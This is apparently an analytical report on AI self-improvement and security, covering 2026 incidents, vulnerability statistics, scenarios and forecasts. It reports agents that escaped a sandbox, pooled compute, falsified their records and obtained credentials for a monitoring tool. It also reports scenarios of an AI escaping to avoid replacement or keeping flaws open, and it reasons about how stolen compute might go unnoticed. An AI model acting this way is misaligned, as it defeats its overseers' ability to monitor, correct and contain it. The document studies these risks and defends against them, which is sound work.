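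In OpenAI's account, the agents pooled the computing power they had been given for separate tests and worked on falsifying their records, both to get a better test score. The account describes no attempt to copy out a model's weights or train a better model. The case therefore supports the claim about security much more than the claim about self-improvement, and it doesn't settle whether an AI could use such access to speed up its own development.

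OpenAI staff found notes from an internal model on how future versions could get round the company's security, according to a Reuters story recounted in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). It is unclear whether the model was one of those that attacked Hugging Face. Notes like these could help a later model break out faster, but they would not make it better at AI research.

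### A warning, or weak isolation

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, called the OpenAI case a wake-up call. He asked what companies should expect from much more powerful models if they can't contain one at this level. Cotra says relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. She thinks companies also have to train models that aren't inclined to cheat.

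Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of nuclear plant safety systems, blames the sandbox's poor isolation. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one wasn't sealed, because it let the models contact a service that was itself online. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media UK that the case had less to do with models going rogue than with the infrastructure and controls around them (*Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a similar point about oversight in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, calling reading the agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

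Khlaaf better explains what went wrong in 2026. Anthropic believes its cases would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI already had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests. It calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models can make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

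Safeguards that cut the rate of misbehavior a hundredfold might still not be enough at the scale on which these companies work. If a model misbehaved in one run in ten without safeguards, it would do so in one run in a thousand with them. At that rate, it would misbehave in about 141 of 141,006 runs, the number covered by Anthropic's first search alone. The rate should be much lower in ordinary chatbot use, which gives a model far less reason to attack anything.

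The evidence for Hobbhahn's view is mostly the agents' persistence. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. After OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, the agents took two days to find others. Physically disconnecting the systems from networks would have stopped them, but a company can't easily do that when its models need to install software and work across thousands of machines. OpenAI's stricter controls have already delayed its research, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

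OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show the alert is a false alarm. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took about half a day to spread. The time limit would be less useful against agents that interfered with the monitoring first, and the July agents had already obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools.

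## Internet-wide records of flaws, attacks and repairs

Public records of software flaws and attacks cover far more cases than a few break-ins at AI companies, which can't show whether attacks in general have become faster or more common. When someone reports a vulnerability in published software, an authorised organisation usually gives it a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Other organisations keep lists of flaws that they have evidence attackers have used. In the first half of 2026, the catalogue grew much faster than those lists.

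### More than 100,000 new entries

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries between January and 13 November 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The counter CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The monthly pace is therefore about 2.3 times that of 2025, and it seems to be rising. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, showed 57,883 entries after eight months, or about 7,200 a month. If it counts the same records as CVE.ICU, about 16,000 a month have appeared since.

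Forecasts of the number of vulnerability entries for 2026 have been too low. In the middle of the year, forecasters expected roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By September the projection was 96,000, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, and the actual count passed that with weeks of the year left.

Software makers' repair notices show the same surge. Oracle repaired 1,449 flaws in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier, according to *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

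Some of the growth comes from changes in record-keeping, because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers and two large cataloguers have added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). A few entries are false. In July, American and Dutch security agencies repeated a warning about a maximum-severity flaw in the database software SQLite. An AI had made up the flaw, and SQLite's creator had to press for the entry's removal, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*.

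VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people using AI to search for flaws. These people are spread across many companies and research groups, and VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's entries, about half a per cent, to Anthropic.

### METR's study of discoveries

If AI is responsible, the growth should also appear in individual projects with consistent records. Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for it there in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which METR published in August. They had AI agents collect public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked the results as well as they could. They then tested for a change of slope around January 2026, counting every discovery whether or not anyone credited AI with it.

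| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

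Cunningham and Rush describe a sharp acceleration in security. AI may have found many of the flaws at Microsoft despite the low share of credits there, because a company's own staff don't need to name their tools. Microsoft said in July that customers would see more updates as AI helped defenders discover more problems.

The new flaws are less serious on average than one might infer from the totals. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In general, the more serious categories also grew, but more slowly.

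A change of slope doesn't show whether the cause was better models or more searching. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in Mythos Preview usage for finding and fixing flaws, and other companies have similar programmes. Fear of AI may also have led people to spend more on older methods. Cunningham and Rush therefore list spending as one possible reason why security has sped up more than other fields.

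Cunningham and Rush collected seven long-running records of optimisation, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. So by August AI had visibly changed the public record of security flaws but not that of better algorithms, which are closer to what self-improvement requires. However, companies have strong reasons to keep new training methods secret, and METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress was faster inside the company than outside it.

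### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck reports that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, and that this share has held steady through 2026. Even at a steady share, attackers use twice as many flaws if the total doubles. For example, 1.4 per cent of 48,150 flaws is 674, and 1.4 per cent of 100,222 is 1,403.

The share fell from 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The actual increase has therefore been less than twofold. The table compares monthly rates, using the 2025 baseline from VulnCheck (2026) and the half-year count from Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026).

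| Count | All of 2025 | 2026 | Monthly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVE entries (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 2.3 times |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck, first half) | 884 | 495 by the end of June | 1.1 times |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck, to date) | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | 1.8 times |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 1.7 times |

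Judging by VulnCheck's June and November counts, its list of exploited flaws grew by about 83 a month until the end of June and by nearly 200 a month afterwards. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck and METR's study both concluded that exploitation was growing much more slowly than discovery, but they had data only up to the summer. Garrity warned that it was too early to tell, since attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public. If the November figure counts the same thing as the June one, exploitation has begun to catch up with discovery. But part of the increase could come from VulnCheck finding evidence of older attacks or widening its sources.

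The 1.4 per cent figure divides the number of flaws added to the exploited list in a period by the number published in the same period, though many of the exploited flaws are older. Zero Day Clock avoids this ratio because issuing CVE numbers more freely raises the number of entries without affecting the number of attacks. Some of the fall since 2025 may therefore be due to more CVE numbers being issued.

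The lists also miss attacks. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as decoys. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these decoys, and only 12 of those 61 were on the US government's list.

So far, attackers don't seem unusually drawn to flaws found with AI. They had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI, or 1.3 per cent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. Most of these flaws have also been public for only a short time.

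Garrity's count includes 28 exploited flaws in AI products, such as tools for building models and running agents. In one case the attackers stole passwords or keys, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. An AI company might run tools like these alongside its own models, so these attacks are more relevant to an AI's own security weaknesses than attacks on shop websites are.

### Time to exploit

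"Time to exploit" normally means the time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first known attack that uses it. Published figures vary widely. Garrity reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Zero Day Clock's mean on 23 July was minus 8 hours, down from 21.5 days in 2025.

The time from disclosure to attack can be negative because attackers sometimes use a flaw before anyone discloses it. Suppose attackers use nine flaws 40 days after disclosure and a tenth 400 days before. The median is 40 days, but the mean is minus 4 days. The single zero-day makes the mean negative, even though owners had 40 days to patch each of the other nine flaws.

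All these figures also leave out the roughly 98 or 99 per cent of flaws with no known attack. A median of 80 days therefore applies only to the few flaws that are known to have been attacked, and attackers will probably never use most of today's new flaws.

Many readers saw the negative figure in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026). The column concludes that the time for patching has run out and that organisations need automated protection. Pascal Geenens works for Radware, which sells protection against attacks. The figure comes from Zero Day Clock, which uses public sources, but the conclusion is Geenens's own and goes too far. As the example shows, the mean can be negative when only one in ten flaws is a zero-day, so a negative mean doesn't indicate, as Geenens says it does, that most of the flaws in the data are zero-days.

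Zero Day Clock also reports that more than 80 per cent of the exploits in its data were zero-days. That is hard to reconcile with Garrity's figures, in which the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent in the first half of 2026. Applied to VulnCheck's totals, those shares give about 256 flaws for the whole of 2025 and 116 for the half-year, so there was no surge. The two datasets must differ in which flaws they include.

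Google's figures also show no surge of zero-days. It counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*. In September 2026 Google attributed the year's rise in exploitation to faster use of flaws that were already public, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". For example, one group of attackers was using a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, found by an AI research agent, within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had started using it by the seventh day.

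The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80 is better evidence of acceleration than the negative mean, because a few extreme cases hardly affect a median. But a surge of new flaws could lower the median without anyone working faster, since more of the flaws available to attackers would be recent. The fall also does not come from an increase in very quick attacks, since Garrity found about 200 flaws in the first half of 2026 that attackers had used within 31 days, in line with earlier figures of 196 and 194.

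The security company CrowdStrike instead measures from the release of exploit code, when the hard part, writing the exploit, is already done. Where such code was publicly available, 88 per cent of the attacks CrowdStrike observed began within 48 hours of its release, according to Cornelißen.

In tests, Mythos Preview took an average of 55 minutes per successful exploit. The 80-day figure is much longer mostly because it includes the time before any attacker takes an interest in a flaw and the time before anyone notices the attack. AI that writes exploits faster doesn't shorten either of those periods.

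### A zero-day exploit made with AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit let an attacker bypass the second step of a two-step login in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The group planned to use it against many victims at once, but its mistakes probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* adds that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia were using AI to research vulnerabilities.

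Google could detect the criminals' use of AI only if they left signs of it, so there may have been earlier cases it missed. A good exploit is also only one part of an attack, and people seem to have handled the rest of this one badly.

The amount of exploit code online is a poor substitute for counting such cases. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, close to their total for all of 2025. But Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the staff most often rejected entries on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, because the entries contained no exploit. Many were AI-written descriptions or placeholders.

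### Slow repairs

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to search widely used software for flaws, gives the clearest view of what happens after flaws are found. Anthropic opened a public ledger in May. By November it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to VulnCheck's count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed.

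The real share is probably higher, because VulnCheck had credited 442 CVE entries to Anthropic by then, and maintainers usually publish an entry when they have a repair ready. Even if all 442 flaws had been repaired, they would make up less than a tenth of those on the ledger. Some of the rest may be duplicates, or too minor for anyone to fix. VulnCheck has persistently criticized Glasswing and sells data that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, but the numbers come from Anthropic's own ledger.

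Writing the repairs is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes on average. A maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to confirm that each report is real and that the repair breaks nothing else. To cope with this work, the cURL project has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public since 26 October, so that more people can help with them. It still takes reports of serious flaws in private.

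Users then have to install the patch. Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched machines, says organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. In the BeyondTrust case, an agency that met this deadline would have patched just before the first attacks. The order doesn't bind companies, hospitals or local governments.

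### Who gains

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and 126 other organisations signed an open letter warning that current defences would not withstand AI-driven attacks for much longer (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA estiment que les cyberdéfenses actuelles ne tiendront bientôt plus*). The worry is reasonable, although some of the signatories sell the AI they recommend for defence. Google thinks attackers may now find it easier to use AI to work out a flaw from its patch than to look for zero-days. If so, each patch that defenders publish helps attackers target everyone who hasn't installed it yet. Defenders are publishing more than twice as many patches as before.

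Garrity expects defenders to gain more, because software makers with access to the best models can find flaws before attackers do. Old flaws should also run out, since a properly repaired flaw is gone for good. According to Geenens, when many people search the same code with AI, someone is more likely to find and report a flaw that an attacker has been keeping secret, so the flaw loses its value sooner. In the short run, that gives attackers a reason to use the flaws they have saved.

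How much the total number of flaws falls depends on how many new ones programmers add. Suppose they add 50 flaws a year to a large program, and defenders remove a fifth of those present each year. The total settles at 250, because a fifth of 250 is 50. If AI lets defenders remove two-fifths a year, the total falls to 125. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code, and so the number of new flaws, the total returns to 250. AI lastingly reduces the total only if it increases the share of flaws removed each year by a larger factor than the number added.

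METR's figures, which end in August, show reported flaws increasing in every project in the table. If old flaws were running out, a project such as Firefox or OpenSSL would report fewer each year for the same amount of searching. We would expect an increase early in a clean-up, but also if the supply of flaws were very large. The danger from slow repair is easier to see, because attackers are using more flaws than they did in 2025 and thousands of reported flaws still have no patch.

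## Scenarios and expert forecasts

There is no public record of an AI breaking into computers to improve itself. To work out how self-improvement and the exploitation of security weaknesses might combine, people have written scenarios, or detailed stories about one possible future, and estimated the probabilities of the main events. Writing a scenario requires giving dates and quantities for each step, which lets readers check whether they fit together, but a scenario is not evidence that its events will happen.

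### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next one. The pace in the table is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to what people would achieve without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Newest model | Pace | State of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
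| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | People lead, with AI assistants |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | AI does all the coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times | Most people can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Each copy is better at AI research than any human |

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The scenario allows for a shortage of compute for experiments. In March 2027, OpenBrain's coding workforce is equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but the pace of progress only quadruples. Extra labour still keeps speeding up progress, which would not happen if Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate were right.

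AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI models that get better at hacking as they get better at research. By January 2027, Agent-2 could break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, if it wanted to. But none of OpenBrain's models escapes. Agent-4 has its own goals by September 2027, but it has more to gain by staying in its data centre, because the company trusts it to design its successor and run the company's computer security.

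In AI 2027, humans carry out the only break-in that speeds up anyone's research. China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027, in less than two hours. The Chinese company that receives them still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. In this scenario, then, a stolen model is valuable to someone who already has a lot of computing power.

Agent-4's patience makes sense only while it expects to keep its position. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version by another author, Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 because it realises that the company is about to replace it with a safer AI. It then starts developing its own successor. Weaker AIs have been operating outside any company's control since mid-2026 in this version and number about 100,000 by November, but they lack the computing power to improve themselves much. In the real incidents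 of 2026, by contrast, the agents ran on their own companies' computers throughout.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give escape a larger role in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes from the company that trained it, secretly gathers money, computers and human helpers, and only later becomes superintelligent. They offer the story as one illustration of how people might lose, and don't claim to know the route or the timing. Whether an escaped AI could really become superintelligent depends largely on how many chips it could use.

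### Stolen and required computing power

Analysts often count AI chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers each used between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, and about half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training. Epoch AI also estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide.

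Nobody knows how many of these an AI could take over and keep, so the table covers several possibilities. The table assumes that an ordinary personal computer does a thousandth of the work of an H100. The last column shows how long each group of chips would take to carry out 10^26 operations if the chips were well connected and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that for training.

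| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI's research and training | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and training, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 100% | 3 days |
| 1% of the world's AI chips | 160,000 | 18% | 18 days |
| 0.1% of the world's AI chips | 16,000 | 2% | 6 months |
| 0.01% of the world's AI chips | 1,600 | 0.2% | 5 years |
| One million personal computers | 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |

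An intruder who held a thousandth of the world's AI chips would therefore have 10 to 100 times less computing power than OpenAI used for research and training. A million hijacked personal computers would provide about a thousand times less than OpenAI used. The gap widens each year if the intruder's stock doesn't grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year.

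Better algorithms, however, reduce the number of chips a thief would need, although the thief would also have to know the new methods. *AI 2027* assumed that training Agent-1 would take 4 × 10^27 operations, or about 20 years on 16,000 chips, but Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a fortieth as many operations.

Smaller thefts could also support some research. In one day, 16,000 chips provide 384,000 chip-hours, or 128 times what Epoch AI gave each model to invent a new training technique. An escaped AI could use that to test many small ideas, but it couldn't easily find out which ones still work in a large model, which matters if many improvements depend on scale.

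Stolen chips would be better suited to running copies of a finished model than to AI research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's AI compute and uses 6 per cent of it to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. At that rate, an intruder with a thousandth of the world's compute could run about 21,000 copies. But OpenBrain uses 25 per cent of its compute for experiments, which is 50 times the intruder's total. METR (2024) found no decisive barrier to uncontrolled agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. A population like that could earn money or break into more computers without making much progress in AI research.

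### Connection and detection

The times in the table also assume that the chips can work as one cluster. The researcher Ege Erdil called it almost impossible to train a leading model across ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, March 2025). But companies have already trained several leading models using large data centres at more than one site, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* disputes the usual view that a large training run needs all its chips in one place.

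Newer training methods need less communication between chips, so slow connections are becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found that training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year and was technically feasible at the scale of leading models. It still thought that developers working this way were unlikely to gather enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade. Unlike those developers, whose participants are willing, an intruder would also have to keep the computers' owners from noticing.

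AI chips are expensive enough that owners are likely to notice losing many of them. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 16,000 of them are worth $768,000 a day. Taking over that many from one owner would be hard to hide, but taking over 16 from each of 1,000 owners would cost each owner only $768 a day, and some might not notice for weeks. If each owner had a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, however, about ten would notice on the first day and about a quarter within a month, and any of them could warn the others. Owners would therefore probably discover and stop a six-month training run. A short break-in might go undetected, since two of the companies that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed by the time Anthropic told them.

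Chips inside the AI's own company would be much more useful. One per cent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, and these chips were already well connected and close to the company's code and training data. Unapproved work might also be harder to spot among thousands of legitimate experiments. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers in July 2026, so such access is possible.

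An AI that exploited its own security weaknesses might not speed up AI research overall. If it already runs most of its company's experiments, it gains little by secretly taking 1 per cent of the chips. It would have a reason to take them if it wanted to build a successor that the company would not approve. In that case, the intrusion would affect who controls the next model more than when it arrives.

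### Faster research also speeds up repair

*AI 2027* assumes that, for a time, thousands of copies of Agent-2 exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. But if better AI finds flaws faster, defenders can use it too, and the company that trains a model has it before anyone else.

That assumption is plausible for most of the world's computers, because better AI speeds up only part of a repair. Suppose an exploit and a repair each take 10 days to write, and the repair takes another 20 days to check and install. A model that halves the writing time cuts the attacker's total from 10 days to 5, but the defender's only from 30 to 25. However fast later models write, the defender still needs 20 days to check and install the repair, unless AI or a change of rules shortens that step too.

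Rapid progress also makes every delay more dangerous. In the scenario, overall AI progress in June 2027 is about five times its normal speed. If a repair took 30 days to reach every machine, AI would advance in that time as much as it would in about five months at normal speed, and the attackers' tools would improve accordingly.

An AI company can fix flaws faster in its own systems because it doesn't have to wait for volunteers or customers to install the fixes. Quick repair wasn't enough to stop OpenAI's agents in July, but a company could also search for security flaws before it starts training a new model.

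The best model for repairing security flaws may be the one that the company is trying to contain. Agent-4, for example, could leave a flaw open for its own use. The company can have an older model check the repairs, as OpenBrain does, but the older model may not understand them. Repairs by an AI should therefore help more against outsiders and weaker models than against the AI that makes them.

### The forecasts of November 2026

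METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to bring their dates forward in November 2026.

Cotra wrote on 6 November that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This is a conditional statement rather than a probability, and it starts from a tenfold labour uplift that Cotra called very uncertain.

Four days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the *AI 2027* group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

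Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under their most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of this was less than 4 per cent. They mostly concluded that the forecast was wrong, rather than the measurement. But METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, a level the scenario reached in early 2026, so actual progress would be well behind the scenario.

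Simple extrapolations by different methods put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods draw on much of the same data from Anthropic. One extends Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

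The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this mainly on progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

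Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful new questions. He argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding as well as solved problems, while AI companies mostly want whatever makes training work better. This is a good argument, but testing an idea about training can take thousands of chip-hours, far more than a computer needs to check a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol had a clear score to aim for in Epoch AI's invention test and still achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

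Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. Clark is well placed to know, but his company also benefits when people believe such forecasts.

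Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on 27 November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

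| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Clark | AI research without human involvement | By the end of 2028 | Over 60% |
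| Kokotajlo | Explosion producing AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

The rows are not directly comparable because they forecast different events. A company could automate its AI research and still have no model that could overthrow anyone. Some of the forecasts also assume that nobody slows down, so a pause would not prove them wrong. Headlines omit these distinctions. The one for Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which could mean a probability of 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

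### How sensitive the dates are

Mowshowitz warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast date a long way. A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows how far. It predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model assumes that the uplift from AI coding tools, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20.

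Kokotajlo's median estimates for August 2026 were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for other values with some supporting evidence. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and METR measured up to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date when uplift reaches 20 |
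|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |

These inputs give dates for the milestone that span 20 months, even though everyone using the model agrees on its form. The forecasters' full ranges were much wider. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10 per cent chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival after October 2070.

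### How earlier forecasts have done

Good and the young Yudkowsky expected faster progress than occurred. More recent forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated its pace. In 2020, Cotra estimated a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052, and she now expects it much sooner.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it makes so many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They revised this estimate to 75 per cent in July and to between 70 and 90 per cent in August. They were grading their own work, but they published the individual predictions and results.

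The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard test of software repairs would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation also rose more slowly than predicted, but its annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated scores on the software test and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

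One of the scenario's predictions for 2026 also looks accurate. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing that year, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending in the third quarter was close to that annual rate.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027. A median that moved two years closer in eight months was not a reliable guide to begin with, and the next large surprise could make it later again. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is still good practice, and the group had said in advance that its forecasts might move in either direction.

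Cotra has one of the better forecasting records, placing third among more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. The survey tested predictions over a single year. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores is useful, but those predictions usually rely on trends that an intelligence explosion would break.

### Surveys

Surveys should give a fairer picture of the field than individual forecasters, who are often well known because they hold striking views, but survey answers depend heavily on the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but for the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The 2047 date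 was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a smaller survey from 2025 that asked about self-improvement directly. All but two of the 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and twenty called it a severe and urgent risk. The answers show that experts take the idea seriously, but not how likely they think it is, since even a sceptic could agree that it "could" happen.

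In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 18 people to estimate the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would contain as much AI progress, measured by effective compute, as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and the other 10 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests.

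| Question | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The second row shows the most useful result, that the groups would largely agree if they saw AI succeed at open-ended research. They agreed that they would learn little from seeing it succeed at day-long tasks, which many of them already expected by 2027.

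The groups disagreed much more about how acceleration would affect the world. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use in one year. The experts' medians were all above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even under an assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to hinder such extreme changes.

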